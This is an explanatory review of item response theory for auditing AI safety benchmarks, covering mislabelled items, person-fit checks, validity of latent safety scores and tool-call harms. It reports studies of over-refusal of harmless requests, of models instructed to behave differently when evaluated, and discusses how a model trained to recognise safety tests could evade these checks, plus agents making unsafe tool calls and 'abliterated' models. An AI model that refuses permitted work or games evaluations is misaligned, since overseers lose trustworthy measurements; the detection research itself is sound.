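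Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, studied 114 language models and 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks test science and mathematics. The other four are preference benchmarks, in which a model must choose the best of several responses to a request. A model passes an item when its answer matches the benchmark's label.

They used the 4PL, which has a floor c and a ceiling d:

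P = c + (d − c)σ(a(θ − b)).

After estimating each language model's θ, they fitted every item twice, once with d fixed at 1 and once with d fixed at 0. In the second case the formula becomes

P = c(1 − σ(a(θ − b))),

which falls from c towards 0 as θ rises. An item is suspect if the falling curve fits better. The method can therefore find reversed items even though it keeps a positive.

The falling curve fitted better for 874 items, about 5 percent of those tested. Among the 200 most suspicious, 95 percent had wrong labels, leaving aside items with no single best answer. If those items also count as faulty, 81 percent of all 874 were faulty, compared with 3 percent of the rest. Ranking items by how often the ten strongest language models disagreed with the label is much simpler and did nearly as well, with 91.5 percent in the top 200. Ranking them by low discrimination in an ordinary 2PL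 gave only 72.5 percent.

Land and Bikel also repeated the analysis with fewer language models. The table shows the percentage of wrong labels among the 100 most suspicious items.

| Language models | Disagreement of the ten strongest | Comparison of rising and falling curves |
|---|---|---|
| 114 | 89.0 | 98.0 |
| 57 | 88.0 | 97.0 |
| 29 | 86.2 | 90.0 |
| 15 | 84.7 | 85.2 |
| 7 | 75.0 | 71.0 |

This is encouraging for safety researchers who have only a few dozen language models. But the smaller groups still ranged in ability from very weak models to the strongest available, while on many safety benchmarks most models score near the maximum, so the result may not hold there.

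The precision figures may be somewhat too high. GPT-5.4 decided which labels were wrong after reading the arguments of other language models, so it may share mistakes with the strong models whose disagreement made the items look suspicious. Removing GPT-5.4's own responses from the analysis left the top-100 figure at 98 percent, but this doesn't rule out shared mistakes. Land and Bikel themselves read all the items above a stricter cutoff and found that GPT-5.4 was often right, though it sometimes endorsed a label when neither answer was clearly better.

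Difficult items can also look mislabelled. The method flagged 6 of 165 science questions from GPQA Diamond, although experts had checked the answers. Weak models seem to have guessed on these questions, while strong ones chose the same tempting wrong answer.

### Faults that refusal benchmarks can hide

Three of the preference benchmarks have safety sections, and the method flagged 164 items in them, between 4 and 7 percent of those tested in each section. In one of these benchmarks, RewardBench, every wrong label that Land and Bikel confirmed marked a refusal of a harmless request as the better response. One such request was for help drafting a legal notice to a neighbour about a shared fence.

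These sections test whether a language model recognises the better response, not whether it would refuse the request, so models with a high θ tend to reject a bad label. In a refusal benchmark, the fence request would behave like the question about dating apps. Strict models would pass it, its discrimination would be positive, and neither audit would flag it. Response patterns can expose a fault only if it makes results on an item inconsistent with results on the rest of the benchmark. Results on a harmless request in a list of harmful ones may closely match the rest.

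Response patterns also cannot show whether an item is faulty when every model gives the same answer. Land and Bikel had to drop 1,685 items on which every language model, apart from the specialised reward models, gave the same answer, and safety items made up a large share of them. They read the 27 items that all these models failed and judged every one to be mislabelled or to have no single best answer. Reading the items that every model fails is therefore a quick check. Items that every model passes could be just as faulty, but there are usually far too many to read.

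Faulty labels can also help identify a misleading score. A reward model is a language model that rates responses, usually to guide another model's training. The reward model Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with the flagged labels on 78 percent of preference items, compared with 38 percent for its peers. An accurate model should usually disagree with wrong labels, so this model's training data may have included benchmark items, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark. Land and Bikel treat the result as a reason to investigate rather than proof, because a model could also have learned the same labelling habits from other data.

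### How plausible is a model's pattern?

Most language models have no collection of wrong labels to give them away. A more general check is person fit, which measures how plausible a model's whole pattern of passes and fails is, given its estimated θ. A common version, l_z, takes the log-likelihood of the pattern, subtracts the value expected at that θ, and divides by the standard deviation:

l_z = (ln L − E) / S, where

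- ln L = Σ [x ln P + (1 − x) ln(1 − P)],
- E = Σ [P ln P + (1 − P) ln(1 − P)], and
- S² = Σ P(1 − P)[ln(P / (1 − P))]².

A strongly negative l_z means that the language model gave many more surprising responses than it should have.

Suppose a test has five easy items (b = −2) and five hard ones (b = 2), all with a = 1. Two language models each pass five items, so both have an average score of 0.50 and a θ of 0. At that θ, the pass probability is 0.88 for an easy item and 0.12 for a hard one, which gives E = −3.65 and S = 2.05.

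| | Easy items passed | Hard items passed | ln L | l_z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model H | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | −1.27 | 1.16 |
| Model J | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | −9.27 | −2.74 |

Model J fails two easy items and passes two hard ones. In a school exam, this pattern might suggest that a pupil had copied some answers or stopped paying attention. A chatbot with the same pattern might be treating some prompts differently for a reason unrelated to their difficulty.

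Person fit works poorly on adaptive tests because they select items that the language model has an even chance of passing. Neither response to such an item is surprising, and the item adds nothing to S² because ln(0.5 / 0.5) is zero. An evaluator who wants to check person fit should therefore add some items that the model will almost certainly pass and some that it will almost certainly fail.

### Models instructed to behave differently in a test

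Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested whether l_z can detect a language model that behaves more cautiously during an evaluation than it otherwise would. They call this sandbagging, although the word more often means doing badly on purpose. They gave language models 196 direct harmful requests from HarmBench, with background instructions saying that an evaluation was under way and that the models should be as cautious as possible. The instructions applied to every request (uniform), only to requests in the category of harm where the model was weakest (targeted), or only to requests containing a particular phrase (triggered).

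To set the cutoff, they calculated l_z for 171 language models without these instructions and flagged any run at or below the tenth percentile, −0.87. This fixes the false-alarm rate at 10 percent for those models, but the rate may be higher for new models because the original ones also helped to calibrate the items. The tenth percentile of a standard normal distribution is −1.28, but estimating θ from the same responses makes patterns look more plausible than they are, so a cutoff based on real models is better.

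| Kind of change | Flagged by person fit | Typical rise in θ |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted or triggered | 90% (targeted), 97% (triggered) | 0.24 to 0.35 |
| Uniform | 35% | 1.69 |

Person fit worked best when θ changed least, because a chatbot that becomes stricter about only one category produces an unusual response pattern. One that becomes stricter about everything looks like an ordinary strict chatbot with a higher θ. Selective changes can still be serious, because a change that hides a model's worst weakness may barely affect its average over 196 requests.

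The percentages come from only about 30 runs of each kind. The 95 percent interval for the targeted runs (28 of 31) extends from about 74 to 98 percent. Person fit flagged a larger share of uniform runs when the instructions offered an incentive (7 of 10) than with the other two wordings (4 of 21).

A flag on its own is weak evidence if test-dependent behaviour is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 language models behave this way and person fit flags nine of them. At a 10 percent false-alarm rate, it also flags 99 of the other 990, so only about 8 percent of the flagged models behave differently when tested. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the cutoff as a policy choice about how many genuine models an auditor is willing to re-examine. An auditor with little time might prefer a stricter cutoff.

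To catch uniform changes, they gave each model a 40-item test and compared the new θ with its earlier one. They flagged any shift larger than the smallest difference that 40 items can reliably detect at that level. This caught 84 percent of the uniform runs. When they flagged every run that failed either this check or the person-fit check, they caught 94 to 97 percent of each kind. The combined false-alarm rate must be at least as high as the rate for person fit alone, since an ordinary model now has two chances to be flagged.

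The comparison requires an earlier θ that reflects the model's normal behaviour. If a chatbot was already behaving more safely than usual when evaluators first tested it, θ will not shift. Better safety training will also shift θ, so a flagged change may reflect a real improvement.

### Is it still the same model?

Many evaluators and users reach a language model through an endpoint whose operator can change the model or its settings without changing the name. A large change may show up in θ. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues estimate that 40-item tests can distinguish 99.5 percent of the 8,911 possible pairs among 134 language models on at least one benchmark. The other 41 pairs have nearly equal θ values on all eight benchmarks, but the median pair still differs on 1,052 individual items across them.

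They therefore used individual responses to identify models. They gave 500 items to each of 16 endpoints and matched each endpoint to the reference model whose earlier responses agreed with it most. This identified 13 of 14 distinct models. The method did not separate two catalogue entries, but these seem to lead to the same model, since their responses differed from each other on at most 9.4 percent of items and from their own repeats on at least 10.0 percent.

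One endpoint's TruthfulQA results changed on 33.6 percent of items within two months, compared with the 2.0 percent expected from ordinary variation. That expected rate is crucial because the median endpoint in the study changed on 25 percent of TruthfulQA items when the researchers repeated the test. If 2.0 percent is right for this endpoint, something about it must have changed, but the responses can't show whether the operator replaced the model, compressed it to save money or changed its settings.

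The three checks need progressively more information. Person fit needs only item parameters, the comparison of θ needs an earlier estimate, and the fingerprint needs the earlier responses. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested the checks on models that followed instructions, but not on models that had learned the behaviour in training or been trained to evade detection. A model trained to evade detection could be much harder to catch. If it recognised every safety test and always behaved like the same, stricter chatbot, its response pattern would be plausible, its θ would stay stable and its fingerprint would match.

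## Does a latent safety score predict behaviour outside the benchmark?

Repairing faulty prompts and checking response patterns make θ a better summary of a language model's results on a benchmark, but people choosing a chatbot usually want to know how it will behave elsewhere. Psychometricians call a score reliable if repeated measurements agree, and valid if it measures what its users take it to measure. A model could get a similar θ each time it is tested even if θ doesn't measure safety.

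Reliability does limit how well a score can predict. Apart from sampling error, its correlation with an outside measure cannot exceed

√(reliability of the score × reliability of the outside measure).

If θ has a reliability of 0.98 and a record of harmful incidents has a reliability of 0.60, the highest correlation we can expect between them is 0.77. Reliability only limits how high the correlation can be, so the actual correlation could be zero.

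Most of the evidence for latent safety scores concerns reliability. It includes the stable split-half estimates in the multilingual study, the accurate short tests of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, and good fit to held-out responses. In each case, researchers used some responses to a benchmark to predict other responses to the same benchmark, scored by the same judge.

Stewart and colleagues adopt a demanding definition of validity from the psychologist Denny Borsboom. A test is valid for an attribute only if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the results. They tested only the first condition, using HarmBench, and found that a single tendency to refuse could not account for the responses. A well-fitting 2PL can't show whether the second condition holds, because it would fit just as well if θ reflected how many similar prompts each developer had used in training.

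### What θ inherits from the prompts

Reweighting a benchmark's prompts with an item response model doesn't add any that are missing. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that most cover a narrow range of situations.

| Feature | Share of the 210 benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Use a fixed set of data | 89% |
| Test only known, predefined risks | 81% |
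| Score mainly or only by pass or fail | 79% |
| Use isolated, single-turn exchanges | 68% |
| State which risks they leave out | 34% |
| Distinguish levels of severity | 17% |

Each of these features limits what θ can mean. In a pass-or-fail response matrix, a slightly careless answer and a complete set of bomb-making instructions both score 0. A graded response model could use finer ratings, but only 36 benchmarks have levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for them.

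For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with 29 experts to review 445 benchmarks of all kinds. About 78 percent of the papers defined what they were measuring, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested ("harmlessness" is one example they give). Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence of validity, 16.0 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and fewer than 10 percent used complete real-world tasks. These figures are approximate, because reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately (0.52 after correction for chance). Fitting an item response model would help with the missing uncertainty estimates, but not with a vague definition or an artificial task.

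### Ability or propensity?

Unlike arithmetical ability, caution in a chatbot can be excessive. Too little produces dangerous answers, but too much makes the chatbot useless to a nurse asking about overdoses. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found almost no correlation (−0.03) between over-refusal and compliance with harmful requests across 21 language models. One of them, Airavata, refused 40.7 percent of harmless requests and still complied with 11.7 percent of harmful ones. In *SSP-Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that refused more harmful prompts also refused many more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.84. The studies used different prompts and models, and several models in the first almost never complied with harmful requests, which leaves little variation to correlate. A high refusal rate alone does not identify a well-behaved model in either study.

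Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, propose a response curve for traits of this kind, which they call propensities. Each item has an ideal band from a lower limit l to an upper limit u, and the probability of a pass is

P = Aσ(a(θ − l))σ(a(u − θ)).

The first σ lowers the curve when there is too little of the trait, and the second lowers it when there is too much. Without a correction, the curve would peak well below 1 on a narrow band, so Romero-Alvarado and colleagues replace a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the band, and set A to 1 / σ(a′r)². The curve then reaches exactly 1 in the middle of the band and stays near 0.5 at its edges.

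Suppose the nurse's question has a band from −2 to 2 on a scale of caution, with a = 1, so a′ is 1.65. The table compares the two-sided curve with a 2PL with the same slope and a difficulty of −2.

| Caution (θ) | −3 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2PL | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.96 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Two-sided curve | 0.17 | 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.17 |

The 2PL treats the most cautious chatbot as the best, whereas the two-sided curve gives it the same chance of passing as the most reckless one, so we need other items with different bands to tell the two apart. If u is infinite, the formula reduces to the 2PL. The 2PL suits a flagrantly harmful request, which a chatbot can't handle badly by being too cautious.

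A single scale of caution doesn't capture how well a chatbot tells harmful requests from harmless ones. Suppose a chatbot needs a θ above 1 to pass a disguised harmful request and a θ below −1 to pass an alarming but harmless one. No value of θ gives a good chance of passing both. A chatbot that understood the requests would pass both easily, so the item response model needs a second trait to represent that skill.

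In this method, GPT-4.1 assigned each item's band by reading it against a written rubric, so a language model's θ doesn't depend on which other models took the test. The ratings are fairly rough. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, released rubrics and 8,376 synthetic items for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and need for power. On a seven-level scale, a language model rating the finished items matched the intended band exactly for 30.5 percent of them and came within one level at both ends for 83.2 percent. They did not estimate any AI system's propensity.

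Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used system prompts to push each of 12 language models towards or away from a trait. For most combinations of model and trait, the estimated θ followed the instruction closely (correlations of at least 0.9). This is the kind of causal evidence that Borsboom's definition requires, but the test is rather transparent, because a model told to seek risks is then offered a choice between a risky and a safe option.

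They also trained programs to predict which questions each language model would get right on six existing benchmarks, using ratings of the abilities each question demands. Adding propensity ratings for introversion, risk aversion and a habit of answering without knowledge raised AUC by an average of 0.019 (p = 0.0068) on benchmarks the programs had not seen. On new questions from familiar benchmarks, the gain was only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. These gains were in predicting correct answers, and nobody has yet shown the same gain for predicting harm.

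### Conduct that depends on the situation

In *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*, Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026) more generally regard abilities and propensities as dispositions, like the fragility of glass, which is a fact about what would happen if something struck the glass. An ability shows in how success changes as tasks get harder, and a propensity in how behaviour changes with incentives, such as a sympathetic justification, a user who would be disappointed by a refusal, or signs that nobody is watching.

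Two invented chatbots receive the same harmful request under four levels of pressure:

| Pressure to comply | None | Mild | Strong | Extreme | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot M complies | 0% | 5% | 15% | 60% | 20% |
| Chatbot N complies | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The chatbots have equal averages, and a Rasch model would also place them at about the same θ on a long test. But M is safer for ordinary users and much more dangerous when the user is persistent.

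Voudouris and colleagues object to item response models that infer difficulty from the responses alone. A high difficulty estimate, b, means only that many language models failed the item. It doesn't show why the item was hard, so researchers can't use it to write a new item of known difficulty or to predict behaviour in situations too dangerous to test. They also object that a language model's latent score, θ, can change when other models join the analysis, since a disposition belongs to one system and shouldn't depend on which others were tested.

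They accept item response models that have a theory behind them, and mention the linear logistic test model, which builds an item's difficulty from features that researchers measure in advance:

b = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

For example, q₁ might be the strength of the user's justification and q₂ the clarity of the harmful purpose, and the weights w come from the data. If the formula predicts the difficulty of new prompts, that is evidence that these features matter. Voudouris is also a senior author of the study by Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, which infers difficulty from responses alone. The two positions are compatible as long as θ is treated only as a summary of behaviour on a benchmark, not as a measure of a disposition.

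### Do other safety tests agree?

None of the three main item response studies of safety reports a correlation between θ and agent tests, red-team results or incidents in actual use. The available evidence is about average scores, but it should also apply to θ, because θ and average scores rank language models almost identically on a full benchmark.

In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested 13 open language models on five benchmarks whose harm categories all come from AI companies' usage policies. They scored every set of prompts with every benchmark's scoring method. Changing the scoring method shifted a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (a median standard deviation of 0.155 compared with 0.099), though they call this only suggestive because they tested just 13 models. The safest and least safe models mostly kept their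 places in the ranking, but one model tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 places.

They then applied a standard that the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed in 1959. If a category of harm is a real trait, rankings for that category on different benchmarks should agree more than rankings for different categories on the same benchmark do.

| Category | Same category, different benchmarks | Different categories, same benchmark |
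|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Fraud and deception | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| Political campaigning | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| Privacy | 0.29 | 0.69 |

A language model's privacy rank on one benchmark predicted its ranks for other harms on that benchmark better than it predicted its privacy rank on another. A θ for privacy estimated from a single benchmark would therefore largely reflect how that benchmark tests models. Four of the ten categories met the standard, but by at most 0.03, which is too little to mean much with 13 models. Three of the 13 were "abliterated" versions, modified to remove the tendency to refuse, and such extreme cases probably raised the correlations.

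*SSP-Bench* compared existing safety tests with newly generated prompts. The correlations ranged from −0.06 to 0.68 across tests, so some tests hardly predict results on the new prompts. A typical ranking still holds fairly well, since the old and new rankings put 82 percent of pairs of language models in the same order.

### From refusals to actions

An agent can do harm without writing a harmful sentence, for example by transferring money or opening a patient's records. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave each of five language models 384 harmful requests, first as chat messages and then in versions that offered tools. Fixed rules flagged unsafe tool calls, such as an unauthorised transfer.

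| | Refused in chat | Made an unsafe tool call | Made an unsafe call after refusing in chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 29% | 23% |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 54% | 52% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 11% | 10% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 17% | 13% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 35% | 29% |

The last column counts only requests that the language model had refused in chat. Across the five models, the rank correlation between chat refusals and avoidance of unsafe calls is −0.1. Five models are far too few to estimate a correlation, but the table shows that the first column can be badly misleading. Qwen3 refused almost as often as Llama but made nearly twice as many unsafe calls. Command R's low figure is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model called a tool for only 11 percent of harmful requests and every one of those calls was unsafe.

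Some of the gap may come from wording, since the tool versions named specific tools and the chat versions did not. Adding explicit safety reminders to the system prompt reduced unsafe tool calls after a chat refusal from 25 to 3 percent for Gemma, but only from 63 to 39 percent for Qwen3. *Mind the GAP* (2026) found a similar mismatch between words and actions in six frontier models, and the wording of the system prompt changed their tool-call safety by 21 to 57 percentage points.

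The program around a language model can also change the result. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports that a map-reduce scaffold, which splits a task among several calls to the model, has a "number needed to harm" of 14, or roughly one additional failure in every 14 cases. A latent score from plain chat therefore describes the model only in that setting, and an agent built on the model needs to be scored separately.

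However, short tests sometimes give similar results to longer ones. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) compared single-turn and multi-turn refusal rates on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents. Across eight language models, the two rates differed by 0.063 on average. The single-turn rate was higher for four models, and the multi-turn rate was higher for the other four. The number of turns may matter less than whether the prompts resemble an agent's work.

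### Rare harms and actual use

A score could predict every failure rate correctly and still rank language models wrongly by the harm they do, because harm also depends on how often people make each request and how bad the consequences are. Suppose a benchmark has 90 prompts asking for pirated films and 10 asking for help with nerve agents. Model K complies with 10 percent of the film requests and none of the nerve-agent requests. Model L complies with 2 percent of the film requests and 10 percent of the nerve-agent requests. L's expected average score is 0.97 and K's is 0.91, so L ranks as safer even though it is the only one that helps with nerve agents.

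Suppose a million conversations include 10,000 requests for pirated films and 10 for nerve agents. K helps with 1,000 of the film requests, while L helps with 200 of them and one of the nerve-agent requests. K is safer if the nerve-agent answer does more than 800 times as much harm as a pirated film. Yu and colleagues recommend this kind of calculation, and show that systems with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold in implied risk when the calculation includes estimates of real-world prevalence.

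*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) is the most direct test against actual use, and covers OpenAI's GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. It compares two ways of forecasting how often a new model will misbehave after release. One uses a set of challenging prompts, much like a safety benchmark, and the other runs the model on a sample of real traffic. For GPT-5.4, the researchers made the forecast without knowing the outcome.

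The simulation gave better estimates than challenging prompts for six of nine categories of disallowed content. If the two methods were equally good, the simulation would do at least this well about a quarter of the time. It was better in all four categories where the rate of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only two of the five where the rate changed less. Challenging prompts may therefore be least dependable when a new release behaves very differently from the last one. The study follows successive models from one developer, so it can't show whether a benchmark ranks different developers' chatbots correctly.

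### What a validation study would need

A convincing study of θ would borrow the blinded forecast and add language models from many developers:

1. Specify the system under test, including its system prompt, tools and filters.
2. Calibrate the items on existing language models and fix all the parameters.
3. Publish a prediction, for example that one additional unit of θ halves the rate of harmful tool calls.
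4. Test language models released after that date, from developers outside the calibration set as well as inside it.
5. Measure harm separately, through incidents in use or agent tests, with graders who do not know the models' θ values.

The study should also check whether θ predicts harm better than general capability does, since many safety scores partly reflect capability. The incident records would have to cover many conversations. If a chatbot does something seriously harmful in one conversation in 10,000, a million conversations would contain about 100 incidents, and the standard error of the estimated rate would be about a tenth of the rate. Usually only developers hold such records, so outside researchers may have to rely on agent tests.

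The number of language models is a bigger limitation. If θ and harm correlate at 0.5 across 20 new models, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.07 to 0.77, and with 60 models it still runs from 0.28 to 0.67.

Defenders of item response models can fairly reply that average scores have the same problem. Truong and Koyejo point out that we can learn little from average accuracy about why a language model succeeds or how its abilities extend beyond a test. An average needs no validation if it is reported only as the share of prompts passed, but someone who calls that share "safety" and uses it to choose a chatbot needs the same outside evidence as they would for θ.

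Finding out whether θ or the average score predicts harm better would take even more data, because the two scores are so similar. Suppose θ correlates with harm at 0.50, the average correlates with harm at 0.45, and the two scores correlate with each other at 0.98. A study would then need about 100 new language models for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference.
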